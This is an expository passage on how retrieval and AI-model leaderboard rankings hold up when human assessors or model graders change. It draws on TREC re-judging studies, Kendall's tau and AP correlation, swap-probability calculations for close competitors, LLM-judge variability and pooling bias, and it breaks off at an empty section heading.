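The first experiment used TREC-4, the 1995 round. The primary assessor for each topic had written it and judged its pool of documents. Two secondary assessors then independently judged up to 200 of the documents the primary assessor had called relevant and up to 200 of those called not relevant. NIST's *Experiment 1* reports 14 assessors in total. According to Saracevic, the overlap among all three assessors averaged 30%. This is compatible with the earlier figures of 0.42 to 0.49, which are for pairs of assessors. Because the secondary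 assessors judged only a sample, the experiment could not detect disagreement about the other documents that the primary assessor had rejected.

Three assessors per topic allow far more than three judgment sets. Voorhees could take the first topic's judgments from one assessor, the second topic's from another, and so on. Each such mixture is a set that TREC might have produced if it had assigned its staff differently. Voorhees, in *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, a set of slides, gives the number of topics as 48, which makes $3^{48}$ mixtures, or about 80 billion trillion. Nobody can try them all, so the method is to draw a large random sample. For a later test on question answering, with 198 questions, NIST's *Judgment Sets ("Qrels")* reports a sample of 100,003. ("Qrels" is TREC's word for judgment sets.)

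Voorhees also built a generous judgment set for TREC-4, which counted a document as relevant if any of the three assessors accepted it, and a strict one, which required all three to accept it. Voorhees then used each judgment set to rank the 33 TREC-4 systems by mean average precision. A system's average precision on a topic is the average of its precision at the rank of each relevant document, counting zero for any relevant document it missed. Mean average precision is the average of these scores over all topics.

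NIST's *Consistency* reports an average Kendall's tau of 0.938 between system rankings from different judgment sets. By the conversion given earlier, 3.1% of system pairs were in opposite order on average, or about 16 of the 528 pairs among 33 systems. Results were similar for other topic sets, measures and types of assessor, and for both group and individual judgments. Rankings were still highly correlated with only 25 topics.

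Voorhees also estimated how likely each pair of systems was to swap order. The method counts the samples in which system A beats system B and those in which B beats A, then divides the smaller count by the total number of samples. The result ranges from 0, for a pair that never changes order, to 0.5, for a pair in which each system wins half the time. Saracevic reports that swaps did occur, but with relatively low probability. This pair-by-pair figure is more useful than tau to someone choosing between two systems, because tau reflects the average share of swapped pairs and their pair may be much less stable than the average.

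The value of 0.938 probably slightly overstates how stable the rankings would be between two entirely separate teams of assessors. Two random mixtures use the same assessor on one topic in three, on average, and their judgments on those topics are identical.

The second experiment came closer to that. Assessors at the University of Waterloo judged more than 13,000 documents for the 50 topics of TREC-6, and Voorhees ranked 74 systems using Waterloo's judgments and then NIST's. The two sets of judgments overlapped by only 33%, less than those of pairs of NIST's own assessors in TREC-4, yet Voorhees again concluded that the relative performance of the systems was stable. A later paper that repeated Voorhees's method on newer data lists a correlation of 0.89 for the original study but doesn't specify which comparison it comes from. If that is the TREC-6 figure, about one pair of systems in eighteen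 changed order, nearly twice the share in TREC-4.

The scores themselves changed with the assessor, so these experiments don't show that measured failure rates are close to the true ones. In her slides, Voorhees calls the absolute score "not meaningful" and warns against comparing scores from two different TREC collections.

### Are the assessors anything like users?

Four years before Voorhees's paper, Harter (1996) argued in *Variations in relevance assessments and the measurement of retrieval effectiveness* that researchers knew many things affected relevance judgments but assumed, with little testing, that the differences did not matter. Harter called for thorough tests of whether and when variations in judgment affect the results. Voorhees's experiments provide a good part of that testing.

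They do less to answer Harter's other complaint, that approaches to evaluation "must reflect the real world of real users." Harter mostly dismissed the studies by Lesk and Salton, Cleverdon, Kazhdan and Burgin because he thought they did not deal with what influences those users. An assessor works from a fixed topic, while a person with a real problem may already know half of what a document says.

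Voorhees replies in the slides that these tests are meant to measure how good a system's ranking is, not how satisfied its users are, and that the two call for different studies. A laboratory test leaves users out to control more of the conditions. It also costs less and makes it easier to find out why one system beats another. Since the aim is to compare systems, differences between judges matter only if they change the comparison. Voorhees adds that techniques developed in the laboratory have often improved systems in actual use.

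The reply works if users differ from assessors in ways that affect all systems alike, or at random. It fails if users care about something that every assessor ignores and some systems handle better than others. For example, one of the assumptions Voorhees lists is that assessors judge each document independently, so ten copies of one news story can all count as relevant, although a user would want only one. Every assessor who follows the rules will overrate a system that returns many copies, so changing the assessor would neither alter the ranking nor correct the error.

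Re-judging can therefore reveal a style error only if the judges' tastes differ. Evidence from use can in principle reveal errors that all assessors share. Voorhees points to laboratory techniques that later worked in practice, but the slides don't name them. Such success shows that the tests were right often enough to be useful, but not that they were right about any given pair of systems.

### A modern collection judged again

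Newer test collections differ from the ones Voorhees studied in ways that could weaken the result. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on the collection from TREC's 2019 Deep Learning track. Its 43 topics are Bing queries with no description or narrative. The documents are short passages, which assessors graded on four levels instead of two.

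Eight researchers in information retrieval served as new annotators, two to each topic. They re-judged every passage that the original assessors had found at least related to the query, and a sample of the rest, making about 1,125 judgments each. They knew that someone had already graded the passages but didn't know the grades.

Agreement between the original assessor and the new annotators was low. Kappa was between 0.11 and 0.19 on the four-grade scale, depending on the group, and rose to between 0.28 and 0.31 when the grades were reduced to relevant and not relevant. The new annotators agreed with each other somewhat better, at 0.34 to 0.47, perhaps because they worked under the same conditions.

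Without narratives, annotators had to guess what the searcher wanted. For a query about types of dysarthria (a speech disorder) from cerebral palsy, one annotator imagined someone worried about a sibling's future. The other imagined a reader who knew the medical terms and needed only the connection between the two conditions, and rejected nearly every passage. Parry and colleagues also had annotators judge three queries again with a fixed narrative. The query that had caused the most disagreement still caused more than the other two. This suggests that a narrative can't fully resolve an ambiguous query, though three queries are very few.

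The ranking of systems was nearly as stable as before. The new judgments lowered most systems' scores, as an error shared across systems would, but Kendall's tau between the official ranking and rankings based only on the new annotators averaged 0.879, which means about one pair of systems in 17 changed order. For 10,000 random mixtures that included the original judgments, tau averaged 0.897, or about one pair in 19.

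Systems built on large language models, or trained to imitate them, moved most in the rankings, while many systems that work by matching words kept their places. One of the language-model systems uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to reorder the results of another search method. It fell significantly when those results came from BM25, a standard word-matching formula, but moved less when they came from a neural search model. Pairs that often swapped places despite clearly different scores typically consisted of one system based on a language model and one based on a smaller neural network. Random error should mostly reverse pairs that are nearly tied, so these swaps look more like style error.

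Parry and colleagues suspect that newer systems have become fitted to the original assessors' opinions. Papers at just two conferences in 2024 cited the collection 32 times. Developers keep the designs that score well on it, then train new systems to imitate the best old ones, so one assessor's reading of a vague query can influence systems built years later. A system could then drop in the rankings under new judgments without being any worse for users.

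The evidence for this explanation is mixed. RankZephyr, a smaller model trained on a large model's rankings, often moved up under the new judgments. Its developers had also trained it to be less sensitive to the order of the documents it receives, and Parry and colleagues think such sensitivity is the most likely reason the GPT-4o system had trouble with BM25. That weakness is unrelated to fitting old judgments and would hurt the system under any assessor, though perhaps not equally.

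They also treated the new annotators as search systems, ranking passages by their grades and scoring the ranking against the original judgments. Ranking by the average of the two annotators' grades gave an nDCG of 0.81 over the first ten results. The best automatic systems reached 0.78 to 0.80, and 43 topics are too few to distinguish those scores from the annotators'. Among judged passages, however, the annotators' top 100 contained 86% of the relevant ones, compared with 67% for the leading systems based on language models.

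To score 1 on this collection, a system would have to agree completely with the one assessor who judged each topic, and even other competent people do not. Above about 0.81, a higher score may only mean that a system predicts that assessor's opinions better than an informed colleague could. An AI benchmark has a similar ceiling if its answer key consists of one grader's opinions.

### The same pattern with model graders

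Some AI tests now include a small version of Voorhees's experiment, with models as the assessors. *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models act on needs that a user has implied but not stated. In the "recovery" part, the user signals that the task is finished, and the model passes if it adds something useful based on an earlier detail. For example, it might suggest that a user about to load a car for an event pack in reverse order of installation. A grader marks each response as a pass, a partial pass or a fail, using a rubric written before the response.

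The original grader was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best on recovery. Harfi and colleagues checked whether the grader favoured models from its own family by having Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6, from other developers, regrade seven models on 50 of the 198 dialogues. The three graders agreed only moderately on individual responses, with pairwise kappas of 0.35 to 0.46.

Their rankings of the seven models were more alike. Spearman's correlation, which compares each model's position in two rankings, ranged from 0.64 to 0.89 overall. For recovery alone, the rankings by GPT-5.4 and Claude had a correlation of 0.96, which means that only two neighbouring models swapped places. The lowest value, 0.64, is much less reassuring, because it could result from one model dropping four places and the four below it each moving up one.

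GPT-5.5 came first on recovery under all three graders, but its lead was 25.5 percentage points under GPT-5.4, 8.2 under Claude and 5.0 under Kimi. Harfi and colleagues consider the smaller margins more conservative. If the 50 dialogues were typical, they contained about 48 recovery responses per model, so a five-point lead amounts to two or three more passing responses.

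## When a change of grader changes the ranking

In most of the experiments where rankings held, the new judges resembled the old ones. They were trained assessors, researchers, or people who knew the subject. Rankings changed more when the new judges knew less about the task or had less reason to be careful.

### Topic authors, experts and everyone else

*Relevance assessment* (Bailey, Craswell and colleagues, 2008) compared three kinds of judge. "Gold" judges wrote the topic and are experts in the task behind it, "silver" judges are experts who did not write the topic, and "bronze" judges are non-experts who did not write it. Agreement between the groups was low, but the effect on the system ranking depended on which group replaced the gold judges. *Assessors Agreement* (Palotti, Zuccon and colleagues, 2016) reports the correlations for 33 TREC topics. Kendall's tau between the gold and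 silver rankings was 0.96 or 0.94, depending on the measure, and between gold and bronze it was 0.73 or 0.66. Replacing the gold judges with other experts therefore reversed 2 or 3% of system pairs, while replacing them with non-experts reversed about 14 or 17%.

Bailey and colleagues apparently weren't sure how serious that is. In the published abstract, they call test collections "not completely robust" to such a change of judges and warn that bronze judges may be unable to stand in for experts. An alternative abstract, which NIST lists under Soboroff, Bailey and colleagues (2008), reports the same findings but calls collections "somewhat robust" and says bronze judges can be used with some caution. Either description fits a tau of about 0.7. At that level, good systems mostly still rank above bad ones, but a claim that one particular system is better than another may not hold.

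Palotti and colleagues ran their own test on a collection of health queries like those people type when trying to diagnose themselves. Medical students, paid 20 euros an hour, had supplied the official judgments. Unpaid medical students then judged documents for 44 of the queries as a class exercise, and laypeople judged the same documents. The table shows how closely the ranking of 42 system outputs based on each group's judgments matched the ranking based on the paid students' judgments. It also includes rankings based on random labels as a baseline.

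| Source of the new labels | Tau, using precision in the top ten | Tau, using mean average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid medical students | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Laypeople | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Random assignment | 0.42 | 0.60 |

A tau of 0.64 is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds, because random labels reached 0.60 on the same measure. Random labels probably do this well because a system can earn credit only for documents that somebody judged, so systems that return many judged documents score well under any labels. Anyone who reports a tau for a cheaper grader should therefore also report the tau for random labels on the same data.

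Medical training had no clear benefit here, since the unpaid students came closer to the paid students on one measure and the laypeople came closer on the other. But the comparison isn't fair, because the unpaid students had a time limit and no training with the software, while the laypeople had training and no time limit. The unpaid students also tended to judge whether a page matched the query, while the paid students were supposed to judge whether it supported the correct diagnosis. Judges who look for a match with the query instead will probably favour systems that are good at matching words, which is a style error.

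(Palotti and colleagues also report tau values of 0.90 to 0.95 when they exchanged the labels of paid students who had judged the same queries. Only 13 of the 66 queries had a second paid judge, however, so most of the labels were identical in both rankings.)

A later study suggests that the gold and bronze labels can hide what matters. For *On the Ordering of Pooled Web Pages, Gold Assessments, and Bronze Assessments* (2023), Sakai, Tao and colleagues acted as gold assessors, writing 50 topics for a web search test and judging 10,333 topic-document pairs themselves. Five computer science students at Waseda University in Japan and five professional labellers from a Chinese company judged the same pairs as two separate bronze groups.

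The topic authors accepted 31% of the documents as relevant, the professional labellers 36% and the students 46%. Although the labellers and students are both "bronze" assessors, the labellers took about 41 seconds per document, twice as long as the students, and went back to correct a label 17 times per topic, compared with 5 times for the students. Sakai and colleagues conclude that bronze assessors' motivation or training may matter more than whether an assessor is gold or bronze.

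The topic authors also rechecked some of their own verdicts. They looked again at documents that they had rejected and bronze assessors had accepted, and decided that almost half were relevant after all. They re-examined only documents that someone else had accepted, which may have swayed them, and they did not check whether they had wrongly accepted any documents. Still, a topic author's first verdict evidently shouldn't be treated as absolute truth.

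Some remedies take little extra work. Sakai and colleagues describe a study in which non-experts produced better labels after experts wrote short statements of what each searcher wanted. In another study, crowd workers judged more accurately when they had to copy out the passage that justified their verdict. In a follow-up with 4,991 judgments, those from crowd workers who gave such reasons produced a system ranking very similar to the official one.

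### Assessors who err in one direction

Real assessors differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell which fault changed a ranking. Carterette and Soboroff (2010) therefore simulated the faults in *The Effect of Assessor Errors on IR System Evaluation*. They started with judgments from a TREC track that had a very large number of topics and few judgments per topic, then replaced some assessors with artificial ones. These included optimists who accept too much, pessimists who reject too much, and assessors who tire, rush through topics they dislike, or let their previous verdict influence the next. Averages were robust to these errors, but system rankings could change a lot.

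Optimists did more damage than pessimists, which makes sense when relevant documents are rare. Suppose a pool of 200 documents contains 20 relevant ones. A pessimist who rejects a quarter of the relevant documents leaves 15 marked relevant, all correctly. An optimist who accepts all 20, plus a tenth of the irrelevant documents, adds 18 false ones, so nearly half of the documents marked relevant are not. Systems that happen to return the false ones rise in the ranking. Carterette and Soboroff therefore suggest that when several people judge a document, it should count as relevant only if a clear majority accept it, for example two out of two.

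The advice depends on which verdict is rare. If an AI model answers 95% of prompts acceptably and the grader is looking for failures, "failure" is the verdict to treat with suspicion, and a lenient grader wrongly fails fewer acceptable answers. But it also misses real failures, which may be a much worse mistake in a safety test than in a search test.

The simulated faults are exaggerated, but people show milder versions of them. *The Crowd is Made of People* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022) analysed large-scale labelling by crowd workers and found that labels varied with the time of day, the day of the week, fatigue and task switching. Workers also anchored on earlier items when judging later ones and favoured the left side of the screen. These effects can change the ranking of systems if one system's outputs always come last or always appear on the left, but they probably do little harm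 if every system's outputs are spread evenly over the day and the screen.

### A stricter standard

A ranking can also change even when the assessors agree perfectly, if the researcher changes which documents count. Suppose system A returns six relevant documents, one of them excellent, and system B returns four, three of them excellent. A ranks higher if every relevant document counts, but B ranks higher if only excellent ones do.

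This happened with real systems in TREC's 2000 web track. Search companies had argued that web search engines should be tested on finding the best pages, because the web is so large that no user wants all the relevant ones. Voorhees (2001), in *Evaluation by Highly Relevant Documents*, had assessors grade pages on a three-point scale and also pick the best page for each topic. The systems' relative performance depended on which documents counted as relevant, which supports the idea that some techniques are especially good at finding highly relevant pages.

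Scores under the stricter standard are also less stable. Each topic has few highly relevant documents, so one changed judgment can move a score a lot. The problem is greatest when assessors choose a single best page. They frequently disagreed on which page was best, and results based on one assessor's choices differed widely from results based on another's. Voorhees found that discounted cumulative gain, the graded measure described earlier, was a good compromise because it gives the best documents more credit but still uses all the judgments.

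A pass mark creates the same problem in AI grading. Suppose model A scores 7 out of 10 on every answer, while model B scores 10 on half of its answers and 4 on the rest, so both average 7. With a pass mark of 6, A always passes and B passes half the time. With a pass mark of 9, A never passes and B still passes half the time, so the ranking reverses even though the scores are the same. An evaluator who chooses the pass mark after seeing the scores can therefore often choose which model ranks higher.

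### Close competitors

Even an unbiased change of grader moves scores a little, which can reverse the ranking of two nearly tied systems. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) tested this on MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six AI models. Two crowd workers and two screened experts voted on each comparison.

Jha's main analysis uses the 2,885 comparisons on which the two crowd workers agreed with each other and the two experts did too. The crowd and the experts still reached different verdicts on 23.6% of these comparisons. They named opposite winners on 9.2%, and in the other disagreements one group called a tie. Yet both sets of labels ranked the six models in the same order. On MT-Bench, the benchmark's creators and recruited experts named opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 comparisons, and their labels also ranked six other models in the same order.

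One explanation is that disagreements cancel in the average. Another is that the models were simply too far apart to change places. A short calculation helps to separate the two. Suppose that model A leads model B by a gap $g$ under the old grader, and that the new grader shifts A's score by $s_A$ and B's by $s_B$. The order reverses if B gains more on A than the gap:

$$s_B - s_A > g$$

If the shifts are independent, centred on the same value and have standard deviation $\sigma$, their difference has standard deviation $\sigma_d = \sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. If they also follow a normal curve, the chance of a swap is

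$$P(\text{swap}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{g}{\sigma_d}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below a given value. The chance is 50% for a dead heat and falls as the gap grows. A shift that is the same for every model drops out, as the shared error did in the earlier account.

In MultiPref, switching from experts to the crowd moved the models' win rates by between -2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. The standard deviation of the shifts was 1.9 points, and Jha puts that of the difference between two shifts at 2.6. The five gaps between neighbours on the leaderboard then have these chances of reversing:

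| Gap between neighbours (points) | Chance of a swap |
|---|---|
| 11.1 | about 0.001% |
| 2.9 | 13% |
| 2.8 | 14% |
| 2.5 | 17% |
| 0.8 | 38% |

The closest pair of models had a 38% chance of swapping places but kept their order. Two models need to be about 4.3 points apart before the chance of a swap drops to 5%. More comparisons would reduce only the random part of the shifts. With roughly 3,500 comparisons per model, random disagreement alone should move a win rate by about one point, so much of the 1.9-point spread probably reflects a real difference between what experts and crowd workers prefer.

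Longer leaderboards leave less room between neighbours. Jha spreads different numbers of models evenly over the same range of win rates, about 20 points, and works out the chance that at least one pair of neighbours swaps. If $p$ is the chance for one pair, the chance for a board of $K$ models is $1 - (1 - p)^{K-1}$:

| Models on the board | Gap between neighbours (points) | Chance that the order changes |
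|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 | 28% |
| 10 | 2.2 | 86% |
| 20 | 1.1 | 99.97% |

This extrapolation assumes that the shifts follow a normal curve, are independent between models and stay the same size on a longer board. It also assumes that the models are evenly spaced, which is generous, because real leaderboards tend to have clusters of close competitors. The formula treats neighbouring pairs as independent, although each model belongs to two pairs. That probably makes the figures slightly too low, since a shift that moves a model away from one neighbour moves it towards the other.

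The size of the shifts is the weakest point because it comes from only six models. The true spread of the difference could plausibly be as small as 1.6 points or as large as 6.4. At 1.6 points, the chance of a change falls from 86% to about 53% on a ten-model board but stays above 99% on a twenty-model board, so only the claim about twenty models is fairly safe.

Jha offers one check, but it is weaker than it seems. Resampling the MultiPref comparisons changed the order of the six models in 28% of samples, the same figure the formula gives for six evenly spaced models. This agreement looks like a coincidence. The real models aren't evenly spaced, and the chance that their order changes can't be 28% if one pair alone has a 38% chance of switching places. With the actual gaps, the formula gives about 60%. Resampling also keeps the same annotators and varies the comparisons, while the formula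 assumes new annotators with new preferences.

Although the exact order of a long leaderboard is almost certain to change, most pairs of models will stay in the same order. On the evenly spaced twenty-model board, the same assumptions imply that about 13 of the 190 pairs would swap, nearly all of them close neighbours. That gives a tau of about 0.86, similar to the 0.88 that Parry and colleagues found when new annotators re-judged a search collection. The AI result therefore agrees quite well with the findings from search once they are on the same scale.

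In Jha's data, the number of reversed verdicts is also a poor guide to whether a ranking will change. The two experts disagreed on half of the full set of comparisons, so Jha tried several rules for counting split votes. Under one rule, experts and crowd named opposite winners on 29.8% of comparisons and the ranking stayed the same. Under another, they did so on only 16.8%, but four of the six models changed position and tau fell to 0.47. Jha attributes this to how the latter rule interacts with the annotators' overall preference for the second answer. Fewer reversals can evidently change a ranking more if they mostly go in the same direction.

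A stable leaderboard is not evidence that individual labels are reliable, because its scores average over many labels. When labels are used one at a time, for example to train a model or to check a grader, there is no averaging to offset the reversed verdicts.

### Repeat runs, prompts and different judges

When a model grades answers, the scores can change for three reasons: the model may give a different verdict on a second run, a different set of prompts might have favoured other systems, and another judge may favour different answers. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, measured all three. Four judges each graded saved answers from ten AI models, and repeated the grading until they had done it ten times. The judges were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, all since superseded. Ayyagari fixed each judge's version and set the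 temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, to zero. Many evaluators expect these settings to make verdicts repeatable.

On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 prompts where the judge compares each answer with a fixed reference answer, two runs of Gemini as the judge disagreed on 4.9% of verdicts. Gemini gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5% of comparisons, and on the remaining 12.5% two runs disagreed about 40% of the time.

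Averaging removed most of this noise from Gemini's ranking. The sets of the best one, three and five models were the same in every run. The exceptions were close competitors, as the swap calculation would predict. On AlpacaEval 2, a similar benchmark of 805 prompts, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B had win rates of 39.6% and 39.3%, and Gemini reversed the expected order in four runs out of ten. Haiku changed only 0.13% of its Arena-Hard verdicts between runs, yet its top five changed in at least 36% of pairs of runs because two models were nearly tied for fifth place. Sonnet 4.5 was noisier, and its top three changed in at least half the pairs of runs. (All these rates may be too low, since the cloud service could have returned some stored verdicts instead of new ones.)

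The limited sample of prompts mattered more than run-to-run noise. To measure its effect, Ayyagari recalculated the ranking 20,000 times, each time drawing 500 prompts at random from the original 500, with repeats allowed. If two neighbouring models kept their order in fewer than 95% of the draws, the benchmark could not reliably separate them. Gemini's Arena-Hard ranking had six such pairs out of nine. There were still six after the run-to-run noise was removed, and three when the prompts were held fixed and only the noise remained. An evaluator who wants to separate close models should therefore spend money on more prompts before repeat runs.

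Neither would settle disagreement between judges, which was the largest of the three effects on some comparisons:

| Judges compared | Tau on Arena-Hard | Tau on AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Haiku 4.5 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.42 | not available |
| Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.56 | not available |
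| Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.78 | not available |

Two runs of the same judge on Arena-Hard produced rankings with an average tau of 0.90 to 0.98, so random variation between runs can't explain a tau of 0.64 or 0.42 between judges. A tau of 0.64 means the judges ordered about 8 of the 45 model pairs differently, and 0.42 means about 13. With only ten models, a tau of 0.42 is not statistically distinguishable from no correlation.

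Truncated answers may have lowered these values. Ayyagari capped the length of the models' answers, and by a conservative count the cap cut off about 13% of them on Arena-Hard. One judge may mark down unfinished answers, which would hurt models that write at length, while another grades what is there. The cap barely affected AlpacaEval 2, where the tau between Gemini and Sonnet 4.5 was 0.96, compared with 0.64 on Arena-Hard. This is consistent with truncation causing much of the disagreement, although the two benchmarks also have different prompts.

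Ayyagari also listed 15 orderings expected from the models' product tiers, generations and public standing, such as a company's larger model beating its smaller one. Twelve held in all ten of Gemini's runs, but only eight held in every run of every judge that tested them. In two of the failures, all the judges rated the expected winner worse, so not every failed expectation is a fault in the grading.

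The way an evaluator asks for the verdict can matter more than the choice of judge. In one of Jha's tests, the same model graded 500 comparisons twice, once giving its verdict in a structured format and once as a single number. The verdicts matched on only 47% of comparisons, and the changes were lopsided, with 146 verdicts switching from the first answer to the second and 3 switching the other way. Jha also found that three openly available judges agreed with the crowd's majority more often than with the experts', by 3.7 to 6.9 points, for reasons that remain unclear. A claim that a model grader "agrees with humans 80% of the time" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which humans and which answer format.

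### Agreement where it matters

Kendall's tau can make a change of grader look safer than it is. Most evaluations include some weak systems, which any competent judge will rank below the strong ones, and tau gives these easy pairs as much weight as pairs of closely matched systems. Suppose a leaderboard has ten strong systems and ten weak ones, and a new grader keeps the weak systems in the same order but shuffles the strong ones at random. Of the 190 pairs, the 100 that match a strong system with a weak one keep their order, as do the 45 pairs of weak systems. About half of the 45 pairs of strong systems swap, so tau is about 0.76 even though the new grader can't tell the strong systems apart.

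Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson (2008) found an even worse real case in *A New Rank Correlation Coefficient for Information Retrieval*. They ranked the systems from TREC's 1999 round using judgments of only the first document each system returned, then compared the result with the official ranking. Tau was 0.733 overall. It was 0.955 among the ten worst systems but -0.378 among the ten best, so these judgments put the leading systems closer to the reverse of the official order than to the official order itself. Judging the first six documents from each system raised the overall tau to 0.898, close to the 0.9 that many search researchers accept as good enough, but tau among the ten best systems was still only 0.156.

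Their alternative, called AP correlation, gives more weight to the top. Go down the new ranking from second place, and for each system work out what share of the systems above it belong above it according to the true ranking. Average these shares, then rescale so that a perfect ranking scores 1 and a reversed one -1:

$$\tau_{ap} = \frac{2}{N-1}\sum_{i=2}^{N}\frac{C(i)}{i-1} - 1$$

Here $N$ is the number of systems, and $C(i)$ is the number of systems above rank $i$ that belong above the one at rank $i$. A mistake near the top has a larger effect because fewer systems are above that rank. One wrongly placed system above rank 2 removes that rank's entire contribution, while one above rank 8 removes a seventh of it.

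Yilmaz and colleagues illustrate this with eight systems whose true order is 1 to 8. One method scrambles the best four and the other scrambles the worst four:

| Rank | Top scrambled: system (share correct above it) | Bottom scrambled: system (share correct above it) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 (0/1) | 2 (1/1) |
| 3 | 1 (0/2) | 3 (2/2) |
| 4 | 2 (1/3) | 4 (3/3) |
| 5 | 5 (4/4) | 8 (4/4) |
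| 6 | 6 (5/5) | 7 (4/5) |
| 7 | 7 (6/6) | 5 (4/6) |
| 8 | 8 (7/7) | 6 (5/7) |
| Kendall's tau | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| AP correlation | 0.24 | 0.77 |

Both rankings have five swapped pairs out of 28, so they have the same tau. When mistakes are spread evenly over the ranking, AP correlation equals tau on average, so it is useful to report both. If AP correlation is clearly lower than tau, the mistakes are probably near the top. In one example from TREC's 1998 round, systems were ranked using only judgments of the documents that a single search run had found. That ranking had a tau of 0.954 with the official ranking but an AP correlation of 0.864, and the system it placed first was eleventh in the official ranking.

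AP correlation treats one ranking as the truth. When an evaluator compares two graders and has no reason to trust either more, Yilmaz and colleagues recommend calculating it with each ranking as the truth and averaging the two results. AP correlation also ignores the size of the gaps between systems' scores, so a swap between two leaders that were practically tied lowers the correlation as much as one between leaders that were far apart. An evaluator who wants to replace human assessors with a cheaper grader, such as a model judging relevance for TREC, should also look at the gaps between the leading systems, because people will choose between those systems.

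## Pooling bias and the outputs nobody graded

Comparisons between graders cover only graded items, which are a tiny share of the total in a large search test. TREC's 1999 collection has about 525,000 documents and 50 topics. Judging every document for every topic would have taken more than 26 million decisions, but the assessors made 86,830. The collection's fairness to a given system therefore depends on which documents NIST gave the assessors.

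### How pooling works

Pooling is the usual way to choose which documents to judge. Each group sends NIST one or more runs (a run is one system's ranked results for all the topics). For each topic, NIST merges the top results from many runs and removes the duplicates to form a pool. An assessor judges every document in the pool. When NIST scores the runs, it counts every document outside the pool as not relevant. *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin, 2022) reports that the 1999 pools combined the top 100 documents from each of 71 runs and held between 1,046 and 2,992 documents per topic.

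Researchers assume that unjudged documents are not relevant, though Soboroff (2010) writes of this assumption, "Clearly it is not true." They accept it in the hope that many different systems will together find most of the relevant documents. Suppose that systems A and B each contribute their top three documents to a pool. Document 2 is on both lists, so the assessor reads five documents, and finds that 1, 2 and 4 are relevant. A year later, system C returns document 2 and two unjudged documents, 6 and 7, both of which are relevant.

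| System | Top three documents | Precision with the old judgments | Precision after someone judges 6 and 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| B | 2, 4, 5 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| C | 2, 6, 7 | 1/3 | 3/3 |

C is the best of the three, but it ranks last under the old judgments because of pooling bias. The old judgments also overstate the recall of A and B. Each found two of the three known relevant documents, a recall of 67%, but there are five relevant documents, so their true recall is 40%. This error comes from incompleteness, and it doesn't change the order of A and B. According to slides from NIST, "bias is much worse than incompleteness", and a small, fair set of judgments is preferable to a larger one that may be biased.

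Pooling bias can only lower a new system's score, because an unjudged document never earns credit. If C had beaten A on the old judgments, a researcher could have believed the result, but C's loss is only weak evidence that C is worse.

### Withholding one system's finds

Zobel (1998), in *How Reliable are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?*, measured how much pooling bias changes scores in practice. To simulate a run that did not contribute to the pool, the test takes one that did, deletes the relevant documents that only that run found, and scores it again. On average, scores changed by 0.5% in TREC's 1996 collection and 2.2% in the 1994 one. Later researchers made the test stricter by deleting the relevant documents that only one group had found, since runs from the same group tend to be nearly identical.

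Zobel concluded that the relative performance of systems appeared reliable but that recall was overestimated, because many relevant documents had probably never entered the pools. Both can be true if all the systems lose about the same amount of credit for relevant documents that were never judged. According to a NIST slide, the additional relevant documents that Zobel and another researcher found were spread roughly evenly across systems, though very unevenly across topics. Missing documents then have much the same effect as a strict assessor and hardly change the ranking of systems.

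The 1999 collection was tested more drastically. Of its 4,728 known relevant documents, 1,131 had come only from runs that people had helped with, for instance by rewriting queries. Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin deleted these documents and built new pools from other runs, but the new pools recovered fewer than 100 of them. With about a fifth of the relevant documents gone, the ranking of runs by mean average precision still had a Kendall's tau of 0.98 with the original. The human-assisted runs had led by so much that they stayed ahead on the relevant documents that other runs had also found, and the automatic runs had ranked the lost documents too low for their scores to change much.

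However, Zobel's test can reveal only the loss of documents that at least one system found. If all the systems overlook the same kind of document, withholding any one system won't reveal the gap, and the collection will look fair.

### Collections that outgrow their pools

This problem gets worse as collections grow. Most search systems rank documents that contain the words of the topic's title near the top. If 40 documents in a small collection match the title well, a pool 100 documents deep has plenty of room for relevant documents that use other words. In a collection ten times larger, perhaps 400 documents match the title, and they can fill all 100 places in every run. The assessors then never see the relevant documents that use other words, and a later system that finds them gets no credit for it.

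TREC discovered the problem in 2005, in a collection of about a million news articles. NIST had pooled the top 55 documents from each of 50 unusually varied runs. Sabir Research had built the queries for one run from documents known to be relevant to the same topics in an older collection, so the run relied much less on the words in the topic titles. It scored only slightly above the median, but it contributed 405 relevant documents that none of the other 49 runs had found. Without them, its score would have been 0.202 instead of 0.266. On 48 of the 50 topics, title words were more common in the judged relevant documents than in those from the older, smaller collection.

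Nobody would have noticed the bias if Sabir had not taken part. TREC's web collections of 2004 and 2005 were much larger, with 25 million pages, and most of their runs searched with only the topic title. Withholding one group's finds from the 2005 web collection changed scores by only 3.9% on average, probably because the runs were too similar for the test to detect bias. Such collections are probably still fair for comparing systems that rely on title words.

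Deeper pools help, but they cost more to judge. Voorhees, Craswell and Lin (2022) report in *Too Many Relevants* that most topics in the 2021 round of TREC's Deep Learning track had so many relevant documents that the judging budget ran out before assessors had found an adequate sample.

### Old judgments and neural systems

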